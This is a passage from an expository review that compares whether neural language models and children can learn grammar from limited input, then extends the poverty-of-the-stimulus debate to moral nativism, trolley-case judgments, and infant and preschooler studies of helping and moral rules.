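| Gap after "before" or "after" | 72% | 90% | 93% | 67% at 3, 78% at 4 |
| Gap inside a relative clause | 51% | 49% | 64% | 55% at 3–4, 93% at 4–5 |
| Gap after "whether" or "who" | 93% | 80% | 82% | |
| **Binding, average** | 55% | 67% | 73% | 58% at 4, 89% at 6 |
| Who is in the same clause? | 66% | 83% | 92% | |
| Who is the whole subject? | 45% | 51% | 55% | |
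| **"Wanna"** | 80% | 84% | 93% | |

The children had to act out sentences or produce their own, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models'. Even so, between the ages of four and six, children go from modest scores on binding to near mastery, while the models average only 73% after 100 million words, at least twice what a five-year-old has heard.

The models' 72% average on islands combines very high scores on one kind of island with chance-level scores on another. The highest score is the least convincing, because many of those pairs contrast "What did the girl see that he likes?" with "What did the girl see whether he likes?", and a model could do well on them just because "that" is much more common than "whether". The results for gaps after "before" and "after" are better evidence, because both versions contain the same words and leave one verb without its object, and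 the scores rise steadily with more training text.

The results on binding are similarly split. After training on 100 million words, the models nearly always connect "herself" with someone in the same clause, but they do little better than chance on sentences such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "himself" refers to the dad and not to the girl mentioned inside the same phrase. The "wanna" result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could prefer "When do you wanna go?" just from having learned that "go" takes no object.

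The models learned almost nothing about yes/no questions. Their score of 54% is statistically distinguishable from chance only because there were so many test items. When Yang and colleagues put the direct evidence back at about the rate at which children hear it, the score after training on 10 million words stayed at 54%, so the missing sentences cannot explain the failure. An ablation experiment is most informative about rules that a model learns when the evidence is present, and these models did not learn this rule in either condition.

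The researchers also tried to help the models with three biases that children might have, using the 10 million filtered words:

- They first trained a model on strings of nested brackets, to give it a weak bias toward hierarchical structure.
- They used sentence trees to guide which words a model linked to one another, a much stronger bias toward grammatical structure.
- They made a model favor nearby words at first and then reduced this preference by 40% with each pass through the text, to imitate a child's growing memory.

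The tree-guided model and the model with growing memory improved on broader grammar tests, but none of the three biases raised overall accuracy on PoSH-Bench by more than a trivial amount. The tree-guided model did best on binding but worst overall, and training on brackets helped somewhat with questions. Children may combine several biases, or these may be the wrong ones. Either way, adding some grammatical structure to a network is not enough to make it learn as children do.

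### The BabyLM Challenge and its critics

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train language models on limited text and try to score as high as possible. On BLiMP, which has 67,000 minimal pairs, the best entrants have reached about 80% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. The most successful networks fill in blanks using the words on both sides, an advantage that no listener has.

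The contest also used the test described earlier, in which networks sort sentences by either a grammatical or a superficial feature. Scores run from −1, for a network that always uses the superficial feature, to 1, for a network that always uses the grammatical one. Most entrants in the first contest scored below zero. The winner, trained on 100 million words, scored 0.10.

In September 2026, Bazin and colleagues reviewed these contests together with the experiments on CHILDES, parasitic gaps and PoSH-Bench. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as "developmentally realistic" data, and their training text varied widely. Yedetore and colleagues used only transcripts of conversations with children. The winner of the 10-million-word category in the third BabyLM contest used no speech to children. In PoSH-Bench, such speech made up 40% of the smallest collection and 18% of the 50-million-word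 one. Children's experience varies too. The Tsimane, an Amazonian people, direct very little speech to their young children.

Their objection to repeated passes through the data also applies to PoSH-Bench. Its settings allowed roughly a hundred passes through the smallest collection, although training ended sooner if a model stopped improving. Children also tend to hear simple sentences before complex ones, but BabyLM entrants who arranged their training text in that order did not get consistently better results.

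The review also questions the tests. Ranking the two sentences in a minimal pair may be an easier task than judging a single sentence, which people can do. BLiMP mostly covers patterns found in any large body of text, so good scores on it do not refute arguments about rare ones. The same kind of model does worse on the rare patterns in PoSH-Bench.

Models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES and models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia both scored 61% on BLiMP, so the type of text seems to make little difference. Bazin and colleagues draw the more ambitious conclusion that networks and children must learn differently. They argue that if networks learned as children do, realistic input should affect their performance.

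That conclusion may be right, but equal averages are weak evidence for it, because the type of text can raise scores on one rule and lower them on another. In PoSH-Bench, models trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 62% on yes/no questions and 21% on "wanna", while those trained on the filtered child-like text scored 54% and 80%. Without "wanna", the averages at 50 million words are 66% for Wikipedia and 64% for the child-like text. Wikipedia's longer and more complex sentences may be what models need to learn the question rule, and it presumably contains very few instances of "wanna".

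The review's main verdict is more modest and better supported: models trained on realistic amounts of text have not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

### Impossible languages

Besides the complaint that models learn too little, Chomsky, the linguist Andrea Moro and others have objected that they learn too much. They argue that people cannot naturally learn some conceivable languages, and that a network that learned these "impossible" languages as easily as English would not be learning as people do. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* quotes Moro's definition of an impossible language as one whose rules can depend rigidly on a word's position in the sequence. A language that always put "not" after the third word would be an example.

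The evidence from people is limited and mixed. In 1993, Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither he nor a comparison group could learn the rules that ignored sentence structure. But he also struggled with some structure-dependent rules that no natural language has. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian, according to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026).

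Chomsky and his allies stated their claim about models in absolute terms but cited only one experiment, on an older type of network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission*. They made several altered versions of the BabyLM text and trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. The models learned normal English fastest. Random word order was the hardest to learn, followed by scrambles that reordered all sentences of the same length in the same way. In another version, the verb's ending came four words after the verb, and models trained on it learned where the ending belonged less well than models whose endings came straight after the verb.

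Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, made similar comparisons with models of different sizes. The table gives the increase in perplexity over normal English, or over the closest equivalent:

| Change | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, different each time | very He bookshelf his messy cleans | +84% | +92% | +39% |
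| Same scramble for every sentence of this length | messy his He bookshelf cleans very | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Every other word first | He his messy cleans very bookshelf | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Verb ending four words late | He clean his very messy bookshelf -s | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Reversed from a random point | He cleans his bookshelf messy very | +10% | +7% | +3% |
| Fully reversed | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | +1% | −0.5% | – |

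The rule that counts four words is closest to Moro's definition, and the largest model has almost no trouble with it. But the larger models had already learned normal language before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered text, so they may have learned to undo the changes, much as a person can learn to read mirror writing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which languages a network could learn as its first, and it supports Chomsky less than it seems to.

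Critics have raised several objections to the original comparison. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models often learn impossible languages just as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are more complex or random. The small penalty for reversed English fits this objection. Hunter objected in a 2025 reply, cited in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), that Kallini and colleagues never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. Their normal verb ending comes right after the verb, which is easy to learn even without any grasp of structure. A rule that puts the ending "four words after the verb" might be better compared with one that puts it "at the end of the verb's phrase". *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish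 between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the original ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary.

Later experiments have not settled the question. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found an advantage for natural language in GPT-2, but ran each condition only once. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes the wider results as mixed. Ziv and colleagues tested more natural languages and found that models mostly could not separate real languages from impossible ones. Yang and others found in 2025 that models could usually separate a real language from impossible versions of it, but that some real languages were harder for them than impossible versions of others.

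*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, which shares some authors with the 2024 experiment, now puts less weight on whether models can learn impossible languages. It focuses instead on what the pattern of successes and failures reveals about useful biases. One candidate is a preference for languages in which words that help predict each other stand close together. Scrambling destroys this closeness, and a preference for it could be useful well beyond language.

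The dispute matters less to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument than either side makes it sound. A network that could learn any language equally well would be a poor model of children but, for the reason given earlier, a better test of whether grammar can be learned without innate help.

### What each side can claim

Empiricists can fairly claim that a child-sized amount of text contains more information about grammar than many nativists assumed. Networks with no grammar deliberately built in learned to avoid gaps in phrases starting with "before" or "after", and to link "herself" to someone in the same clause. They did this without direct evidence of either rule, so nativists can no longer call those two rules unlearnable from such data.

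Yes/no questions, the nativists' oldest example, still give their view some support. Standard networks did not learn to form these questions correctly from either 9.6 million words of CHILDES or 100 million words of mixed text, and parasitic gaps have proved at least as hard. These failures are only suggestive, because the networks lacked much that a child has besides grammar. Still, empiricists have not yet produced a general-purpose learner that masters all these rules from the data a child gets.

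If moral rules resemble grammatical ones, experiments will also have to test them one distinction at a time. A network might learn from ordinary conversation that accidents deserve less blame than deliberate harm, but not learn to distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect. A single average score for moral judgment would hide this, just as the 72% for islands hides a rule on which the models performed at chance.

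## The argument that children lack the evidence to learn morality

The moral nativists' main candidate for a rule that children could not learn from experience is that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. This is the rule behind the trolley judgments. Philosophers call it the doctrine of double effect because it concerns acts with both a good effect and a bad one.

The legal scholar John Mikhail set out the moral poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in a 2007 article on "universal moral grammar" and in the book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Susan Dwyer and Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls’s Linguistic Analogy*, offer related versions. Combined, they run roughly as follows:

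1. People judge trolley cases quickly and in much the same way, even when the cases are new to them.
2. Their judgments follow the doctrine of double effect, which requires sorting an act's effects into ends, means and side effects.
3. Most people cannot state the doctrine, so parents do not teach it.
4. The instructions, praise and blame that children do get fit simpler rules equally well.
5. General-purpose learning would therefore not lead children reliably to the doctrine.
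6. So children have innate knowledge or biases specific to morality.

Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, has since taken up the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument as part of a wider theory. According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, Mikhail wants a set of principles from which every possible moral intuition follows mechanically, rather than a list of intuitions. Such a theory is descriptively adequate if it yields the judgments people actually make, which trolley experiments test. To be explanatorily adequate, it must also account for how people acquire the principles, and the poverty argument is about this second requirement.

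### Four runaway trolleys

The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways. Pushing a man off a bridge involves touching him and creates a new danger, whereas throwing the switch only redirects an existing one. To isolate the difference between means and side effects, philosophers devised two cases in which the bystander only throws a switch. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a heavy man standing on the loop. The other case adds a heavy weight behind the man, which would stop the trolley even if he were not there.

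Hauser and colleagues put all four cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website and counted only the first answer each visitor gave:

| Case | What someone can do to save the five | Hitting the man is | Judged permissible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will hit one person | a side effect | 89% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man into its path | a means | 11% |
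| Loop | Turn it onto a loop, where a heavy man will stop it | a means | 55% |
| Loop with weight | Turn it onto a loop, where a weight behind a man will stop it | a side effect | 72% |

The researchers then asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They accepted any real difference between the cases as a sufficient reason, but only 30% of people could give one for the switch and footbridge cases, and only 13% could for the two loop cases.

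### How Mikhail analyzes an act

The stories never mention means or side effects, and they leave out whether the man would object. Readers supply all this for themselves. Mikhail compares this to seeing, in which the brain works out a three-dimensional scene from a flat image, and describes steps by which people could do it unconsciously. For the footbridge case, they go roughly like this:

1. Put the events in order. Frank pushes the man, the man falls, the trolley hits him, the trolley stops, and the five survive.
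2. Break verbs such as "kill" into causes and effects. "Frank killed the man" becomes "Frank did something that caused the man to die".
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, so preventing a death is good.
4. Assume that Frank is aiming at the good effect, unless something suggests otherwise. Saving the five is then his end.
5. Work backward from the end. Whatever had to happen to bring it about is a means, and any other effect is a side effect.
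6. Look for acts that are wrong unless something justifies them. The man has not agreed to let a trolley hit him and presumably would not, so Frank commits battery, the legal term for harmful contact without consent.

In the footbridge case, the battery is a means, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man. In the switch case, the battery is a side effect, because the five would survive even if the person on the side track jumped clear.

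The man's death is strictly a side effect even in the footbridge case, because he would have stopped the trolley just as well if he had survived the collision. A rule against killing as a means would therefore not prohibit Frank's act, so it matters that Mikhail's analysis is based on battery.

Mikhail's version of the doctrine permits an otherwise forbidden act if the agent does not intend the forbidden act itself, intends only the good effects, does more good than harm, and has no better option. Throwing the switch meets all four conditions, but pushing the man fails the first because Frank intends the battery.

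Mikhail thinks it unlikely that anyone teaches children to do this, since adults do it without knowing how. A parent can say "Don't hit", but that doesn't teach a child how to separate means from side effects, or when saving five people justifies harming one.

### Do people share the judgments?

Hauser and colleagues divided their sample by nationality, religion, age, education, ethnicity and sex, and found no group that failed to distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among the 16 Irish participants. Their results closely matched the results from paper questionnaires in Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke's *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998).

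Most of the people in the web survey came from English-speaking countries, and all of them could use a computer. The researchers reported early signs of the same pattern among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who judged versions with stampeding elephants in place of trolleys. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people found switch the most acceptable and footbridge the least, with loop in between, though approval rates varied by country. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, mentions that East Asians seem slightly less willing than Westerners to sacrifice one person for several.

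Nativists can therefore fairly claim that the ranking is very widespread. People agree much less about how much intentions matter in general. In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. People in all ten took intentions into account to some degree, but some societies gave them far more weight than others, and the weight also depended on the kind of offense.

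A shared ranking also doesn't show that people share a moral faculty. Mallon points out that the same answers could come from one mental system or from thousands working together. A principle can accurately describe people's judgments even if their minds don't use it.

### Would a simpler rule do?

If the doctrine of double effect alone explained these judgments, both pairs of cases should differ by about the same amount. But switch and footbridge differ by 78 percentage points, and the two loop cases by only 17. May also reports that several researchers failed to find the loop effect. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues used close copies of Mikhail's two loop cases and found no significant difference, even though people answered on a fine scale. The wording may have produced the original result, since the story calls the man a "heavy object" in one loop case but not the other.

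Other experiments do suggest that people think harm as a means is worse, but usually only slightly. Meanwhile, simpler features also influence their judgments. Hauser and colleagues describe a study of about 300 people that tested three principles on 18 pairs of cases, and the predicted difference appeared in 17 of them:

| Principle | Could explain their judgments by it |
|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | 80% |
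| Harm with physical contact is worse than harm without it | 60% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 30% |

People also object less to using a lever to drop the man through a trapdoor than to pushing him, although both acts use him as a means. The pushing itself must therefore account for some of their resistance. May considers a single broader rule that might cover most of these findings: the more involved someone is in bringing about a bad outcome, the worse the act.

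This weakens the comparison with grammar at its most important point. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is strongest when learners reliably follow a complex rule where a simpler one would give the wrong result, as English speakers do when they form a question from "The man who is tall is in the room". The loop cases are the closest moral equivalent, because the doctrine of double effect distinguishes between them and a simple rule against pushing people does not. Yet people split 55 to 45 on the loop case, and in some experiments they do not distinguish the two cases at all. If people do not reliably follow the doctrine in these cases, nativists have much less to explain.

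In his reply to Hauser and colleagues, Prinz explains the judgments without any inborn moral principle. On his account, people learn a rule against killing and a rule in favor of helping, and each rule combines a general idea of an act with a disposition to feel anger or guilt about it. The rule against killing is stronger, partly because violence provokes more fear and anger than unhelpfulness does. It applies with full force to typical killings, such as pushing someone to his death, and more weakly to deaths that nobody intended. Prinz also thinks vividness affects the judgments. He notes that the story with the weight introduces the victim in 20 words and the switch story in 10, which might explain why slightly fewer people approve of the action in the weight story.

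This account is very flexible, since almost any difference between two stories could make one more vivid, and Prinz calls it sketchy. But it predicts that people with blunted emotions will judge some cases differently. Hauser and colleagues tested six patients with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions. The patients were unusually willing to endorse acts such as pushing the man, but judged less personal dilemmas normally. Emotion therefore seems to matter in the footbridge case without being necessary for every moral judgment. However, the patients suffered the damage as adults, so they may have learned their moral rules with the help of emotions they later lost.

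### Is the evidence really missing?

In Dwyer's version of the argument, as Prinz reports it, children begin between the ages of two and three to treat moral rules, such as the one against hitting, differently from conventions, such as not wearing pajamas to school. They consider moral violations more serious, and wrong even if someone in authority permits them. Parents do not explain this distinction, they punish violations of both kinds of rule, and their parenting styles vary widely. Dwyer concludes that children have an innate capacity to distinguish the two.

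Prinz replies that parents show children the distinction even if they never explain it. Parents tend to respond to moral violations with force and appeals to other people's rights, and to breaches of convention with reasoning and appeals to social order. Other children also react differently to someone who starts fights than to someone who wears the wrong clothes. A child can learn that an act is wrong without committing it, because a general rule such as "Don't hurt people" also covers ax murder. Prinz knows of no moral inference that children make without enough instruction, and asks nativists for an example.

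The doctrine of double effect is the obvious candidate for a moral rule that children lack the evidence to learn. Suppose a girl shoves her brother aside to reach a toy. On another day she runs for the toy along a narrow hallway, knowing that she will bump into him. If her parents are angrier about the shove, she could conclude that using people as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, or only that shoving is worse than bumping. More incidents like these would not help her choose between the two rules. To learn the doctrine, she would need experiences in which she uses someone without touching them, such as being blamed for tricking her brother into blocking a door.

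Nobody knows how often children have such experiences. Linguists had to count the relevant questions in recorded speech to children before they could say how rare those questions were, and the moral argument needs a similar count. It seems quite likely that parents never state the doctrine, but the claim that children's experience fits simpler rules equally well is still a guess. Hauser and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether a child's surroundings provide enough information. According to May, researchers have found that children as young as three judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, which helps the nativist because young children have had less time to learn.

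The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that people probably evolved to learn norms, but rejects the argument that children lack the evidence to learn morality. In *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010), Sterelny argues that children do not have to work out morality from scattered observations, because adults organize their learning environment and fill it with stories, rules, corrections and chances to practice. Fast judgments that people cannot explain do not have to be innate either, since experienced chess players learn to see good moves at a glance.

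A nativist can reply that adults who cannot state a rule cannot plan lessons around it. This reply is not very strong, because people can pass on a skill without being able to analyze it, as when a child learns to dance by copying a parent. A better reply is that, as with grammar, a child must notice the right feature of each lesson, and an act has countless features. A child who did not already think in terms of goals and causes would learn little from "You did that on purpose!"

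But nativists accept that goals and causes are not specifically moral. Hauser and colleagues say that general abilities first analyze the act, and the moral faculty then combines the results into a verdict. They do not know whether the preference for side effects over means belongs to the moral faculty or to the general abilities. May supports the second possibility with evidence that people see harm as more intentional when it is a means, and judge it more harshly as a result. If that is right, an innate bias may still help children learn the rule, but the bias is not specific to morality, so the argument fails at its last step.

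One historical case is a rough experiment with a child who had no moral education. In 1799 a boy of about twelve, later named Victor, came out of a forest in southern France, where he had apparently grown up alone. The physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard took charge of him and later tested his sense of justice by punishing him after a good lesson. Victor, who normally accepted punishment, fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard saw this as proof that Victor had a sense of justice, but Prinz points out that Itard had already spent a long time punishing him for stealing. Victor may also have been upset simply because he expected praise. Rats can also react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

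### Can parameters explain moral variation?

Prinz uses animals to show how much variation innate traits can allow. Some insects behave in one fixed way. A fish called the blue-headed wrasse can switch between two forms. When the male that leads a group dies, the largest female becomes male. Starlings can learn an open-ended range of songs, but they use an ability that evolved for learning songs.

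In the principles-and-parameters model, morality has a few innate settings for each culture to choose from. Hauser and colleagues give the example of killing for honor. Some societies have expected a man to restore his honor by killing an adulterous wife, while others have expected her own relatives to kill her. A child born with a principle against killing would only have to learn which exceptions apply locally.

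Prinz objects that the exceptions are far too varied. Different cultures permit harm to animals, children, criminals, women, outsiders or teenagers undergoing an initiation, and the permitted harm ranges from brief pain to death. Political disagreements don't look like different settings of one rule either. For example, people who disagree about welfare may be weighing equality against what individuals have earned, which are separate principles.

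Some moral differences are also matters of degree. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Westerners offer about 45% on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average offer was 26% and the most common was 15%. Prinz suggests that the Machiguenga expect less sharing because they live off small family farms and depend little on people outside the family. A switch with a few positions would not produce such a range of offers, and the way offers fit how people make a living suggests that people learn how much sharing to expect.

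Incest rules fit the parameter model better, because cultures mainly differ in how distant a relative must be for sex to be allowed. Hauser and colleagues suggest that evolution set a default against sex with first cousins and closer relatives, and that a culture can change this default. If so, the default is easy to override, since by one estimate about a fifth of the world's couples are cousins. Prinz adds that avoiding something differs from having a moral rule against it. People avoid rotten food without condemning those who eat it, and in one large sample only 44% of cultures had an explicit taboo against incest within the immediate family.

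Nativists do not have to defend parameters. Hauser and colleagues say that their comparison with language would still hold without parameters, as long as some universal moral principles limit how cultures vary and make learning easier. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed a looser version in 2004, with four innate areas of moral concern: suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. In their account, each culture has its own rules for these areas and gives them different weight. Prinz thinks that ordinary emotions could produce the same four areas. For instance, people feel disgust at rotting meat, and a society can teach them to feel disgust at acts it wants to discourage.

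### Rules that are easier to learn

The weaker form of nativism holds only that some moral rules are easier to learn than others, so it could be true even if children can learn every moral rule from experience. Prinz, who rejects stronger forms, compares this ease of learning to people's readiness to fear spiders and treats the weaker form as an open question that experiments could answer. One such experiment would teach children two new rules, one against hurting people and one against touching blue objects, with the same instruction and the same punishment for breaking them, and test whether children learn the rule against hurting people faster.

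They probably would, but the reason would matter. Most people dislike watching others suffer, which could help a child learn the rule without any bias specific to morality. To support nativism as defined here, researchers would have to find an advantage that remained after they accounted for emotions, attention and the child's understanding of other minds. This form of nativism is a much more modest claim than Mikhail's, and it fits the evidence on moral variation far better, because a rule that is easy to learn may still be absent from some cultures.

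### How learning morality differs from learning grammar

Adults tell children which acts are wrong and punish children who commit them, but they seldom punish grammatical mistakes. Adults also express anger about wrongs the child has never committed, so the child can learn that those acts are wrong too. Prinz's reply suggests that children can learn a good deal from this by associating wrong acts with bad feelings and copying their parents' anger.

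Age also seems to matter less for learning morality than for learning language. Adults rarely master a second language as a child would, but people do adopt new moral values late in life, for example through religious conversion. Hauser and colleagues reply that nobody has systematically compared learning a first morality with learning a second. Converts may also keep most of their earlier moral principles, in which case conversion is more like learning some new words than learning a new language.

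Moral views also respond to argument. A linguist who discovers how English forms questions goes on forming them as before, but Hauser and colleagues expect that people who learn about the doctrine of double effect may start to judge cases differently. They give the example of a doctor who may withdraw a dying patient's life support but may not give a lethal injection. The philosopher James Rachels challenged the idea that letting someone die is always better than killing them by imagining a greedy uncle who wants his nephew dead. In one version the uncle drowns the boy in the bath, and in the other he watches him drown. Most people think the uncle is equally guilty in both, and someone who accepts the comparison may change their mind about the doctor. Children also hear adults argue about what is right, so their evidence includes reasons as well as examples.

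Language and morality differ most in what counts as a correct answer. If everyone in a community puts adjectives after nouns, that order is correct in their language. In a moral disagreement, however, each side usually thinks the other is wrong. A child who grew up among slaveholders and absorbed their views would have learned the local morality but would be wrong about slavery. Researchers testing a learner's grammar can generally use native speakers' judgments as the answer key. To test its morality, they must first decide whether they are measuring agreement with a particular group or knowledge of what is right. Any answer key for the loop case would contradict either 55% or 45% of the people in the web survey.

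## Experiments and observations with infants and children

The nativist argument about morality depends on what children know at a given age and what they have experienced by then. Psychologists have run many experiments on what children know but have seldom measured what children experience.

### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence that babies have some moral sense comes from a puppet show. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies of 6 and 10 months a wooden shape with eyes that tried twice to climb a model hill and slid back both times. On its third attempt, either another shape, the helper, pushed it up from behind, or a different one, the hinderer, pushed it down from above. The babies watched these two scenes in turn until they lost interest. An experimenter then offered them the helper and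 the hinderer and noted which one they reached for.

Fourteen of the 16 older babies and all 12 of the younger ones chose the helper. Other babies preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. When the shapes pushed a lifeless object up and down the hill, the babies had no preference.

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. The climber had bounced when it reached the top, and babies may just like bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* discusses this dispute. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes had pointed uphill in the original show, which made its goal clear, but had rolled freely in Scarf's version. In an experiment without bouncing, she found that babies preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill.

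Attempts to repeat the result have often failed. In one, for which Hamlin gave detailed advice on the procedure, 16 of 32 babies reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) was the largest attempt and part of ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories jointly repeat influential infant studies. It tested 1,018 babies between 5½ and 10½ months old in 37 laboratories and included 567 of them in the analysis. All of the laboratories used the same videos. About 49% of babies chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, about 56% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither result was reliably different from chance.

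If about half of the 567 babies saw the version with a climber, chance could shift the result by roughly six percentage points in either direction. The share of babies who show the preference with these videos is therefore far below the 93% found in 2007, and probably below two in three.

Hamlin helped lead this replication. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), the psychologist Michael Frank, another member of the project, thinks that poor execution is an unlikely explanation for the result. He thinks the original finding may have been a false positive, or the new videos may have been unsuitable, for example because they were too fast. The project tested many babies but used only one set of videos. Frank admits that the second explanation is not very encouraging, because a group of experts tried and failed to design a version that worked.

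Hamlin still thinks the preference is real. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that babies have preferred helpers in several other scenarios, and that the preference remains when researchers pool all the studies, including those that didn't find it. Margoni and Surian, in *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, had estimated that about two babies in three choose the kinder character. Including a later analysis, Tan's *Prosocial evaluation* (2024), the estimates range from 58% to 68%. Pooled estimates tend to be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues compared 15 pooled estimates from psychology with large replications of the same effects and found that the pooled estimates were almost three times as large.

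Woo and colleagues also ran a new test over video calls, in which a bear dropped its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 babies looked longer at the helpful rabbit. This is a strong result from a small sample, but the preference nearly disappeared when one rabbit was slightly inconsistent. When a rabbit did the opposite of its usual act once, after four consistent acts, only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. When the exception came first, the babies showed no sign of a preference. Real people are seldom perfectly consistent, so a preference this fragile would not help a baby much at home.

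### Five-day-old babies

Six-month-olds have had time to learn that help is pleasant, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues tested five-day-old babies in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025). They showed, side by side, two silent animations of gray balls and measured how long each baby looked at each animation. In the social version both balls moved by themselves, and in the non-social version one of them was inert. Each group had 18 babies.

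| Animations | Social version | Non-social version |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching / avoiding | 44.5 s / 25.1 s | 30.6 s / 30.8 s |
| Helping / hindering | 45.6 s / 30.1 s | 31.6 s / 37.5 s |
| Helping / hindering, repeated | 45.2 s / 28.2 s | not tested |

In each of the three social groups, 14 of the 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier animation. Geraci and colleagues argue that babies this young could hardly have learned to tell helping from hindering, and this result is the best evidence so far that some preference of this kind is innate.

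The evidence is still far from conclusive. The samples were small, and the researchers could not repeat the non-social version because one of them moved to another university. In the first trial of the original non-social version, babies looked longer at the ball pushing an object down (22.8 seconds against 12.9), so the motion itself seems to affect where newborns look. Babies also have about fifty feeds in their first five days, and each begins when somebody approaches. That might explain an interest in approaching, but it is harder to see how it would explain an interest in one ball pushing another uphill.

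### What a preference for helpers would show

In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013), Hamlin argued that people have an innate "moral core" that shapes what they later learn. She defined a moral sense as a tendency to judge that some people and acts are good and should be rewarded, and others are bad and should be punished. *Origins of Moral Psychology* summarizes her view that a moral sense requires helpfulness toward others, the ability to tell kind acts from unkind ones, and a readiness to punish.

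Reaching for a helper is much less than making a moral judgement. A diner can prefer a cheerful waiter to a gloomy one without thinking the gloomy one has done anything wrong. The 2007 experiment did rule out one selfish reason for the babies' preference, because the shapes had never helped or hindered them. The paper reporting it called this "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements", in a passage that appears in Goldman's *origins of morality puppet show style*.

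Babies may also interpret helping differently from adults. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests that when one character helps another, babies may conclude that the two are close, rather than that the helper is nice in general. Geraci and colleagues say babies might simply like characters who go along with what others are doing.

Some other animals have similar preferences. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) found that chimpanzees and humans are about equally sensitive to helpful behavior, though they act on it differently. According to *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, capuchin monkeys and dogs avoid people who refuse to help someone, while cats and horses do not. If capuchins can prefer helpful people without having moral rules, then the same preference in babies is not enough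 to show that babies have moral rules.

An innate liking for helpers would therefore be a drive, and perhaps a bias that makes some moral rules easier to learn. A child could not tell from it whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Toddlers become more discriminating. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that 16-month-olds preferred a character who helped whoever needed it more. But children that age have had well over a year to learn from other people.

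### Moral rules and conventions

The evidence about older children is more reliable, because they can answer questions. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed that even young children distinguish moral rules, such as the one against hitting, from conventions, such as where to sit at snack time. To test this, researchers describe an offense to a child and ask how bad it is, whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it, and whether it would be all right at another school.

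In 1981, Judith Smetana put such questions to 44 American preschoolers aged from two and a half to nearly five. The moral offenses included hitting another child and taking someone's apple, and the conventional ones included sitting in the wrong place and not saying grace. Children of all these ages thought that the moral offenses were more serious and deserved more punishment, and they were more likely to say that these would be wrong even without a rule. In 1990, Smetana and Judith Braeges tested younger children. Those who had just turned two did not make the distinction. Children approaching three were more likely to say that moral offenses would be wrong elsewhere too, and by three and a half they distinguished the two kinds in several other ways.

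Susan Dwyer concluded that the distinction is innate, because it appears so early and parents do not explain it.

Turiel and Smetana reject this conclusion. They think children work out the difference from the consequences of actions. A boy who is hit cries whether or not the school has a rule about hitting, but when a child sits in the wrong place, nothing happens unless someone objects. Observations by Larry Nucci and Turiel support this view. In 1978, they watched children in ten preschools and found that both children and adults reacted when one child hurt another, but almost only adults reacted to breaches of convention. A child could therefore learn a good deal about the difference by noticing who gets upset.

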